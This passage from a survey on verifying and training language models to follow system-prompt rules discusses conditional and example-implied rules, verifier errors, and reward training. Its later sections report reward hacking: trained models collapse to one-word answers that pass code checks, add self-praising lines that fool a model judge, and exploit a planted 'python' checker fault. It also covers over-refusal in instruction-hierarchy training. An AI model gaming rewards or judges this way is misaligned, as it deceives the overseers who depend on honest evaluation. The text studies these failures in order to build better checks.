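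Qi and colleagues write that conditional constraints account for about 42.6% "of real-world applications", but they don't define the figure. It might be the share of the 707 instructions that contain a conditional constraint, or the share of all constraints before they dropped the untriggered ones. It can't be the share of AgentIF's 50 agents that have such constraints, because 21 agents would be 42% and 22 would be 44%. It can't be the share of scored constraints either, because a mix of 79% plain, 10% conditional and 11% example-implied constraints reproduces the CSR of all 15 models to within 0.3 points, so only about a tenth of the scored constraints were conditional. Without a definition, the figure isn't a usable measure of how common conditional rules are in system prompts.

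Because of their 10% share, conditional constraints also had little effect on the overall ranking. If o1-mini had done as well on them as on plain constraints, its CSR would have risen by only about two points.

### Noticing that a rule applies

*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes having access to a rule from noticing that it applies. In its test, a user mentions a rule once in a long history of conversations, for example that every public endpoint of a web service must limit how often people can call it. Later, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint without repeating the rule. With a simple memory system, the model received the relevant part of the history in all 20 scenarios but applied the rule in only 7.

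In a separate run, Liu and colleagues added a step that collected standing instructions from the retrieved text and put them at the top. The pass rate rose from 52.6% to 94.7%. Using the extra step to write a general summary instead lowered it to 40.0%, so the improvement didn't come just from the additional model call. The sample is small, and the effect may be weaker for system prompts, which already present their rules as instructions. But operators could easily test whether it helps to move an overlooked conditional rule to a more prominent place.

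There is also evidence that models evaluate a condition as a separate step. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied three small open models following the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They took a model's internal activations at one layer on one prompt, copied them into its run on another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed.

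Suppose the original number is 7, so the answer is "dog". One source of activations is the same rule with the number 3, which makes the condition false and the answer "cat". Another source keeps the number 7 but swaps the two words in the rule, so the condition is still true but the answer is "cat". If a layer holds the answer, activations from either source should change the output. If it holds only whether the condition is true, only activations from the first source should change it.

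In a band of middle layers, the first source changed the answer almost every time, while the second almost never did. This result met the strict criterion in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language. In Gemma-3-4B, the pattern reversed at layer 23, right after that band, where the activations followed the answer word.

Thavarasa and Sukumar found no equally general mechanism for choosing a branch. They learned a direction in the activations that swapped "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly, but it had almost no effect on a new pair of words. The result fits Qi and colleagues' distinction between misreading a condition and failing to carry out the rule. It doesn't explain why models fail on long system prompts, because the rules were very simple and the researchers included only cases where the model was at least 85% accurate.

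### Newer models

On newer models, conditional rules no longer look especially hard. Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 60 coding tasks with several turns each. These are the pass rates by type of rule:

| Type of rule | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Commands and prohibitions | 76.0% |
| Numeric limits | 79.4% |
| Conditional requirements | 79.7% |
| Preferences | 90.6% |

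The 3.7-point difference between conditional rules and commands is too small to interpret. A GPT-5.2 judge took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and it agreed with a replacement judge on only 62.1% of a sample of 116. Still, Huang and colleagues' results show no sign of the large gap that AgentIF found in 2025. Better models may be the reason, but the rules also differ. Huang and colleagues kept only rules narrow enough to verify, and AgentIF's prompts cover many kinds of agents besides coding assistants.

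A pass on a conditional rule doesn't show that the rule had any effect, because the model might have behaved the same way without it. Huang and colleagues ran tasks with rules withheld to learn what models do by default. All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that go against default behaviour than on the full set. Rule E probably matches the default, since chat models often number steps without being told to. The shop can test this by deleting the rule from the system prompt and running the same conversations again.

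## Rules shown by example but never stated

No sentence in the prompt states rule F, so the shop can't test the rule by deleting it. The rule appears only in a sample reply that ends with "[T-4821]", and someone has to decide what that ending requires before any verifier can check it.

### What [T-4821] could mean

The operator may want every reply to end with a ticket reference in exactly this form, or may accept any form and position as long as the number is the customer's own. The operator may want the reference only in replies about an open ticket. Or the operator may have pasted in a real reply to show the right tone, including a reference that the shop's helpdesk software had added. In that case there is no rule F, and leaving out the reference is not an error.

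People can't reliably tell which rule a few examples are meant to show. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) showed people two sentences, one labelled X and the other Y, and asked them to label a third. Either of two features could explain the labels, such as whether the subject was human or whether the scene was indoors. When the instructions didn't name the feature, people were right about half the time, which is chance. When the instructions named it, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks.

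Negation was an exception. People scored 100% without being told that the label depended on whether the sentence contained "not". They all seem to assume that negation matters, and most readers may likewise assume that a bracketed reference is a rule. But readers can agree and still be wrong about what the operator meant.

An operator can measure how much people agree on what the sample requires by asking three colleagues to list its rules separately. AgentIF's human review doesn't measure this, because its annotators checked rules that GPT-4o had already inferred. A person may approve a rule such as "end with a bracketed ticket number" even if they probably wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

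### Three ways to check the ending

Suppose the operator wants each reply to contain the customer's own ticket number and doesn't care about its position or punctuation. The evaluator, who doesn't know this yet, could use any of these verifiers:

- A pattern inferred from the sample, which requires a bracketed T, a hyphen and four digits at the end of the reply.
- A written constraint that the operator has confirmed: "Include the customer's ticket number". A program looks for the number from the shop's records.
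- A model judge that sees the sample beside the reply and decides whether the reply follows the sample's format.

For a customer whose ticket is T-5177, the likely verdicts are:

| Reference in the reply | Acceptable to the operator? | Pattern | Confirmed constraint | Judge with sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with [T-5177] | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ends with "Your reference is T-5177." | Yes | Fail | Pass | Could go either way |
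| [T-5177], then "Have a good day!" | Yes | Fail | Pass | Probably pass |
| Ends with [T5177], without the hyphen | Yes | Fail | Fail | Probably pass |
| Ends with [T-4821], copied from the sample | No | Pass | Fail | Probably pass |
| None | No | Fail | Fail | Probably fail |

The pattern accepts the worst reply in the table, which gives the customer someone else's ticket number. It would also reject correct replies once the shop reached ticket T-10000. Allowing any number of digits would fix the second problem, but to catch a wrong ticket number, the program needs the right one to compare it with. AgentIF's code checks receive only the reply, so they couldn't make this comparison.

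Patterns inferred from structured samples have similar problems. If a JSON sample has a field called "discount" with the value 5, an inferred schema might require that field in every answer and accept only whole numbers. It would then reject an order with no discount or a discount of 7.5, but accept one with a discount of 900.

The confirmed constraint makes only one mistake here, on the missing hyphen, which a small change to the program would fix. Its larger weakness is that it covers only what the operator thought of when confirming it. If other software reads the reference number from the last line, it will fail when the number is in the middle of the reply, and this check will miss that. Showing the operator several possible rules, each with a reply it would reject, should reveal more than asking them to approve one rule.

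A model judge can ignore harmless differences in punctuation, but the criterion "follows the sample's format" doesn't specify which features matter. The judge might reject a good reply for being shorter than the sample, or pass one with the wrong ticket number because the ending looks right. Giving it the conversation and the correct number would help it catch the wrong ticket number. For an implied rule about style, such as the one in Qi and colleagues' Shakespearean example, a judge may be the only practical choice, though it may be lenient.

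### Choosing a second sample

A second sample helps only if the possible rules disagree about it. This table shows which readings of rule F would survive each of three additions to the prompt:

| Possible rule | Another reply ending in [T-5093] | A reply that opens with "Ref. T-10052" | A reply about opening hours with no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with exactly [T-4821] | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
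| End with a bracketed T and four digits | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Always include the ticket number | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |
| Include the number if there is an open ticket | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No rule about references | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Another reply of the same kind is the most natural addition, but it rules out only one reading, which nobody would seriously hold, whereas the reply about opening hours rules out three.

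Good samples alone can't rule out the last row, because a reply may include a reference even if nothing requires one. More samples with references make that reading less likely, but a sample labelled as wrong because it lacks a reference, or a sentence stating the rule, would rule it out.

In experiments on models, a single example can also identify the rule. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses sets in which nearly every example fits two rules, such as adding a token twice and doubling the number of tokens. Both rules turn two tokens into four, but the first turns three into five and the second turns three into six, so one example with three tokens shows which rule applies.

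*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with examples that identified the rule, in sets of two, four or eight. Those that identified the rule gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and their advantage generally grew with the number of examples. An operator with room for two sample replies should therefore make them differ in everything the rules leave open.

### AgentIF's high scores in 2025

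In 2025, models tested on AgentIF did better on constraints implied by examples than on any other kind. Twelve of the 15 models satisfied 69.2% to 87.0% of these constraints and 53.5% to 59.8% of plain ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, at 87.0% against 56.1%. The three weakest models also did better on implied constraints, but by less than ten percentage points.

Qi and colleagues conclude that models can infer requirements from examples and meet them, and that operators should put concrete examples in their prompts. This is plausible, since models learn to continue patterns before they are trained to follow instructions. But the same scores could arise if the implied constraints were easier than the stated ones, or if the verifiers checked them more loosely.

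The sample size is a smaller concern. About 890 of AgentIF's 8,415 constraints (10.6%) are implied by examples, but they may include only about 60 different rules because the instructions reuse the same 50 system prompts. With 60 rules, a score near 80% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so ranking models on these constraints is risky. Still, eight models had gaps of more than 20 points, and chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

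Using GPT-4o to find the constraints may have made them easier. It could only list rules that it detected in a sample, and other models probably detect those rules too. This filter affects stated rules less, because the operator has written them all down.

Some of the checks may also be loose. The extraction prompt gives "Follow the narrative style shown" as an example of an implied constraint. In the AgentIF Team's data format, the judge receives only the response, so unless the question describes that style, the judge can't compare the response with it and may pass any competent narrative.

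A difference in content explains little of the gap. Even if the implied rules were mostly about formatting, all twelve leading models scored higher on them than on formatting constraints as a whole. GPT-4o scored 80.8% on the implied rules and 65.8% on formatting constraints.

Models may also have passed without using the sample. If a sample opens with a summary, for example, a model may open with one by default. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 requirements across three tasks, such as writing travel advice. Each prompt stated only half of its task's 20 requirements, and the same validators checked all 20. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, but in 41.1% of cases models still met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For formatting requirements, that share was 70.7%.

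This design needs only one more condition to separate the explanations for AgentIF's result. An evaluator would take the same rules, questions and verifiers, and run each model with the rule stated, with the rule shown only in a sample, and with neither. The explanations predict different scores:

| Explanation | Rule stated | Rule shown in a sample | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models imitate samples well | Moderate | High | Low |
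| The implied rules are easy to follow | High | High | Low or high, depending on the model's defaults |
| The verifiers are loose | High | High | High |

People should also label a sample of the answers, because high scores in all three columns could reflect either good default behaviour or false passes. AgentIF's data marks how each constraint is checked and whether it is example-implied, so an evaluator could start with the 890 example-implied constraints.

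*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that imitating samples isn't always easy for models. It included 200 instructions made up of samples. The harder ones mixed in up to four "noise" samples that used different templates, and the model had to follow the pattern that matched the new question. Most of the 13 models did poorly on these, and even GPT-4 scored noticeably lower than on most other kinds of constraint. The models are old, and operators rarely add misleading samples on purpose, but the result shows how much performance depends on whether the samples agree.

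*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) gave 20 models three examples of simple instructions about answer labels. Fifteen improved, but the gains weren't statistically significant in tests of each label format. These results fit a small, uneven benefit from examples better than the large advantage in AgentIF.

### When a sample breaks a stated rule

Suppose the shop's sample reply lists its steps with bullets, although rule E says to number them. The operator may have added rule E later and forgotten to update the sample. A converter that reads both could produce two conflicting constraints, "number the steps" and "put steps in bullets". If 30 of 100 replies list steps, all 30 will fail at least one of these constraints, so no model can get an ISR above 70%.

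When examples conflict with an instruction, models often follow the examples. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models an instruction, such as to translate every question into Russian. They then inserted between 1 and 50 prewritten assistant answers that did something else, such as translating into French, and had the model answer a new question. They ran 35 trials for each combination of model, instruction and number of earlier answers.

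On average, models followed the instruction in 43% of trials that called for a full response, such as a translation or computer code, and in 27% of trials that called for repeating a fixed word or phrase. On the fixed phrases, individual models ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 49% of the fixed-phrase instructions and 67% of those that called for a full response.

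Reasoning helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it. On full responses, GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 70B from 4% to 60%. But reasoning can also lead a model to follow the examples instead of the instruction. After 43 French answers, Hermes-4 reasoned that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake, and answered in French.

That conclusion is plausible, since a user who has accepted 43 French translations may well want another. Camassa and Shiller scored the answer as a failure because they had decided in advance that the instruction prevailed over the examples. If they had treated the examples as showing what the user wanted, the same answers would have averaged about 57% on full responses instead of 43%.

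These rates don't carry over directly to system prompts, because the instruction came from the user and the contrary examples were earlier turns in the conversation, which a model may treat differently from a passage labelled as a sample. When the researchers told six models that they had fixed the earlier answers, five followed the instruction more often and Llama 3.3 70B followed it less often. Labelling samples clearly may therefore help, but the average gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

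A verifier needs the same information as the model about which source takes priority. The judge prompt in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* ranks rules by authority and resolves ties in favour of the later instruction. A sample and a stated rule in the same system prompt have equal authority, and operators often put samples at the end, so a judge that counted the sample as an instruction would let the bullets override rule E.

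The lowest level in the same scheme, "guideline", is for defaults that even contextual cues can override. Assigning that level to every constraint implied by an example would make stated rules prevail wherever the two conflict. This is a reasonable default, since an operator who writes a rule down has at least thought about it, but an operator who cares more about the example can give it priority instead.

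It is better to find the conflict before running the model. The evaluator already has a checker for every stated rule and can run all the checkers on the sample reply. If the sample fails rule E, either the sample or the checker is wrong, and the operator can correct the error before it affects any model's score.

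## What happens when models are trained or corrected on the verdicts

A wrong verdict changes a model's score in an evaluation, and it can change the model itself if used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a verifier gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

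Suppose the shop uses its code checks as the training reward. A reply to a refund request that contains only the form link and a ticket number passes the checks because it is under 120 words, has the link in its first sentence, lists no steps and ends with a bracketed reference. But it tells the customer almost nothing. Ordinary models rarely write such replies, so the checks' failure to catch them would hardly affect an evaluation. In training, however, the reward would reinforce such a reply as soon as the model happened to write one.

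A common training method called GRPO shows why. It compares the reward *r<sub>i</sub>* of each answer with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if *A<sub>i</sub>* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of 16 answers gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, *A<sub>i</sub>* is 3.9 for the successful answer and −0.26 for each of the others. This is useful when the success is a rare good answer, but training reinforces an answer that passed by mistake just as strongly. If all 16 answers get the same reward, as they do when a judge accepts everything, every *A<sub>i</sub>* is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

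### Random errors and repeatable ones

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors in training and conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a verifier errs at random, with a false-pass rate *a* and a false-fail rate *b*. Bad answers then get an average reward of *a*, and good answers get 1 − *b*. The difference, 1 − *a* − *b*, is Youden's *J*. As long as *J* is positive, good answers get more reward on average, and the errors mostly slow learning.

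Some models can tolerate a lot of this noise. When Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a math test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

Errors that depend on a feature of the answer are more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce that feature. Egashira and colleagues (2026) made a checker for arithmetic problems accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". A model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct checker. When the checker accepted these wrong answers only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit the error.

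A low false-pass rate before training is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train on. If only one answer in a thousand contains the magic word, an audit of a few hundred answers will probably miss the fault. Fuzzing, which Ray used to find gaps in checkers, is more likely to find it because it deliberately tests unusual answers.

False fails can also teach a model unwanted behavior. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. The shop's check for rule D rejects a refund reply that opens with a sentence of sympathy, so training on its verdicts would teach the assistant to leave the sympathy out.

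This evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Studies that trained models on written constraints are a better guide to how training affects whether models follow system prompts.

### Code and a judge in one reward

Peng and colleagues trained two open models with VerIF, the combination of code checks and QwQ-32B that had done best in their pilot. They started from existing pairs of requests and answers and had a model describe constraints that each answer already satisfied, a method that produces few unrealistic constraints. This gave them about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

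The code checks together give one verdict, which is 1 only if the answer satisfies every constraint they cover. The judge gives a second verdict on all the remaining constraints. The reward is the average of the two, so an answer that gets the format right but fails on content still gets a reward of 0.5.

One of the models, Tülu 3 SFT, rose from 33.2% to 54.7% on SysBench, although its training data contained only single requests and no system prompts. The other, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rose from 16.9% to 26.5%. SysBench normally uses a different judge, GPT-4o, so answers that exploit QwQ-32B's judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

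Peng and colleagues then changed the reward and trained Tülu 3 SFT again, but they didn't report SysBench scores for these versions. In the table, Multi-IF covers multi-turn conversations in several languages, and CFBench scores answers to Chinese prompts against checklists.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
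| Code and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B, ignoring constraints that code can check | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code alone | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Code and Qwen2.5-72B (no reasoning) | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Training with a reward from code checks alone gave the worst results on all three benchmarks, and on CFBench the model scored lower than it had before training. About 78% of the constraints in the training data need a judge, so this reward left most constraints unchecked.

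More surprisingly, the judge alone beat code alone even on IFEval, which is scored by programs. QwQ-32B is poor at checking length and keywords, but its verdicts were evidently good enough to learn from. The choice of judge also mattered a great deal, since QwQ-32B without code did better on IFEval and Multi-IF than Qwen2.5-72B with code.

The reward rose fastest when the judge was used alone, and Peng and colleagues suggest that a judge may be "easier to fit or hack". The benchmark scores show little sign of serious hacking, since using QwQ-32B for every constraint lowered them by only two to three points. Each set-up has a single score per benchmark, so differences this small could be chance, including the one-point lead on CFBench for the judge set-up that left out code-checkable constraints.

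A good judge takes a lot of compute to run during training. QwQ-32B needed eight GPUs, and waiting for its rewards took about 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a 7B judge on 130,000 examples of QwQ-32B's verdicts. This judge needed one GPU, and the model trained with it scored 49.5% on SysBench, compared with 42.7% when the 7B judge was used without the extra training. The original 7B judge gave higher rewards at the start, but they grew little, as one would expect if it was too lenient to separate good answers from bad ones.

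### Short answers that pass every code check

IFTrain, the training set that Pyatkin and colleagues released with IFBench, uses code checks as rewards. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on it and measured the length of its answers to 200 held-out prompts during training. The median length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390, while the reward reached its maximum of 1.0.

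That maximum probably refers to the training prompts. At step 180, at least half of the held-out answers had fewer than 30 words, but only 28.5% of all the answers were both that short and highly rewarded. Many short answers must therefore have failed their checks. By step 390, the share of all answers that were both short and highly rewarded had risen to 38%.

One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered "China" and got full marks. Another prompt posed a counting problem and required nested quotation marks. The answer, a long string of numbers in quotation marks, also got full marks.

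The researchers also trained the same model on LIFT-Train, a set of writing tasks built like those in LIFT-Bench. The reward includes a model's judgment of whether each section discusses what it must. The median answer length stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no held-out answer under 30 words got a high reward.

These are the benchmark scores after 180 steps:

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
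|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench (Pyatkin and colleagues) | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set mainly raised scores on the benchmarks that resemble it. Training on LIFT-Train raised scores on LIFT-Bench by 40 points, but this gain is hard to interpret because the same judge and scoring formula produced the training reward. That judge accepted more than half of the bad answers in the comparison with human labels, so some of the gain may come from bad answers that it wrongly passed. Training on LIFT-Train raised scores by less than a point on the two outside benchmarks, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench.

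IFTrain's scores on those benchmarks also fell only slightly, by 1.8 and 0.8 points. They would have fallen much further if the model had answered everything the way it answered the history prompt. It may have learned the shortcut mainly for prompts with the kinds of constraint it saw in training.

Other differences between the two datasets weaken the comparison. IFTrain's requests come from real chats, whereas LIFT-Train asks for documents on encyclopedia topics, which naturally produce longer answers. IFTrain's reward is also close to all-or-nothing, while LIFT-Train gives partial credit. As a control, Goldstein and colleagues used a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, with prompts in the same style as IFTrain's, and again saw no collapse in length. The outlines are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the datasets still differed in topics and partial credit. A cleaner test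 would train on the same LIFT-Train prompts with the content requirements removed from the reward.

Pyatkin and colleagues had already noticed that code rewards could make answers worse, so they added a bonus or penalty from a reward model that rates general quality. The reward behind the one-word answer about China didn't include this, so the experiment shows the risk of using code checks alone but doesn't test the remedy.

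### Answers that praise themselves

A model judge can catch a one-word history chapter, but it can also be misled by claims that a program would ignore. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick on criteria that another model had written for each prompt, with a reward of 1 only if a judge found every criterion satisfied. In early runs, the model added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave those answers undeserved high rewards.

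In one printed example, the prompt asked for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with exactly five exclamation points. The model trained with an ordinary Maverick judge wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation points in the text, and then rewrote the whole invitation repeatedly. A model trained with a judge that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts wrote a single, normal invitation.

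He and colleagues also added two criteria to every prompt. One requires the answer to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires the last sentence to be complete. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give examples rather than a count of hacked answers. The new criteria target a shortcut the researchers had already seen, so they may not stop a different one.

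Training with the fine-tuned judge and the extra criteria raised the share of AdvancedIF conversations in which the model satisfied every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%, and from 42.4% to 51.5% on the system-prompt part. OpenAI's o3-mini scored these answers and had no role in the training, so the gain is more convincing than one measured with the training judge.

The all-or-nothing reward worked better for system prompts than partial credit, which rewards the share of criteria satisfied. Partial credit gave 46.5%, and an equal mix of the two rewards gave 49.5%. The all-or-nothing reward may have done better because a false pass on one criterion earns nothing if another criterion fails, while partial credit still rewards it. AdvancedIF's scoring is also all-or-nothing, which favors a model trained the same way. The overall ranking of the three rewards is less certain, because the mixed reward's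 average is reported as 55.7% but its three component scores average 52.8%.

A judge's error rate can also rise during training. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who trained models on lists of medical criteria and used a panel of stronger models to check the judge. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't satisfy rose from 39% to 65%.

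A strong judge showed no such rise. Even so, judges that compared whole answers without the list preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. A model can therefore meet the listed criteria better while its answers get worse in ways the list doesn't cover. The shop's model, for example, might write a reply that is short, warm and correctly numbered but no longer solves the customer's problem.

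Error rates measured before training don't reveal this change. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. To do this for the shop, a developer would have people label a sample of highly rewarded replies from late in training, where the new false passes will be.

### Code rewards for conflicts with the user

OpenAI used code checks to train models to keep following a system prompt when a user tells them not to. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) say in *IH-Challenge* that they chose code because such conflicts can be subjective and model judges are prone to reward hacking. Each task has a simple rule from a trusted source, such as "You must include the word 'kiwi'", and a Python program that checks whether the model followed it.

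During training, another model writes user messages meant to make the trained model break the rule, and revises its attack based on whether the program passed the answer. The program checks only the trusted rule, so it stays valid whatever the user's message contains. The researchers tested each program on answers that should pass and answers that should fail, then reviewed the programs by hand.

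A model can pass a code check by refusing to answer, for example when the system prompt bans the word "pixel" and a user asks for its definition. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential, and counted refusal as failure.

In an experiment without those tasks, the model resisted conflicting instructions slightly better, at 95.7% instead of 94.1%, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen it. But its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

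After training on all the tasks, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of conflicting instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on an internal test of conflicts between the system prompt and the user rose from 84% to 95%. Many of the tests use model judges and tasks unlike those in training, so the improvement wasn't limited to rules that code can check.

The model did worse in ordinary conversation after the training. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for users' preferred style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these slight regressions, while OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the same figures under the heading "No capability regressions". The drops are small compared with the collapse on IFTrain, possibly because the researchers mixed in some general tasks such as writing and tool use.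 But an operator whose customers rarely try to override the system prompt might not want a model trained this way.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains a model without verdicts, so no verifier has to judge free-form answers. It takes two conflicting instructions for processing a text, one from the system prompt and one from the user, and runs a Python implementation of each. The model then trains on the resulting pair of answers. The method works only for instructions that a program can carry out, which is a narrower set than those it can check. For example, it can't be used to teach a model to write a good apology, even though a program can check that the apology is under 120 words.

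### Correcting a reply before anyone sees it

An operator who can't train the model can still use the verdicts by sending a rejected reply back for another attempt. Su and colleagues tried this with NSVIF on nine instructions, each with 2 to 10 constraints, that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. After each rejection, GPT-4.1 received either a failing verdict alone or an explanation that named the broken constraint.

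| Outcome | Broken constraint named | Bare "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in under three rounds | 5 | 5 |
| Accepted later | 4, all in under five rounds | 1, after 11 rounds |
| Not accepted after 15 rounds | 0 | 3 |

The explanation did not visibly change the number of quick successes, so the evidence that it helps comes from four instructions. Naming the constraint could still plausibly help. A model told that its text is too long can shorten it, but if told only that its answer failed, it may rewrite a part that was already correct. Total word count and tone were among the constraints that took several rounds.

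NSVIF itself decided when an answer was acceptable, and nobody checked the accepted answers separately. Asking for new answers until one passes favors false passes, much as training does. If the verifier has a false-pass rate *a* and the model keeps writing bad answers, the chance that at least one of *n* answers gets through is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

provided the errors are independent. In the larger test, NSVIF with GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 5.4% of bad answers. At that rate, the chance is 24% over five rounds and 56% over fifteen. The real risk was probably lower in this trial, because later attempts were often better than the first, and three instructions went through fifteen rounds without any acceptance. With the plain judge from the same test, which accepted 81% of bad answers, most bad replies would pass on the first attempt.

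False fails make the assistant rewrite good replies. If the shop's checker for rule E doesn't recognize "Step 1" as a number, the assistant will rewrite a reply that was already correct and may break another rule. Su and colleagues also warn that instructions no answer can satisfy could cause endless retries, so the shop should set a limit of perhaps three attempts and then pass the conversation to a person. The conversations that reach the limit are worth reading, because each one is a sign of a weak model, a faulty checker or a pair of rules that no reply can satisfy.
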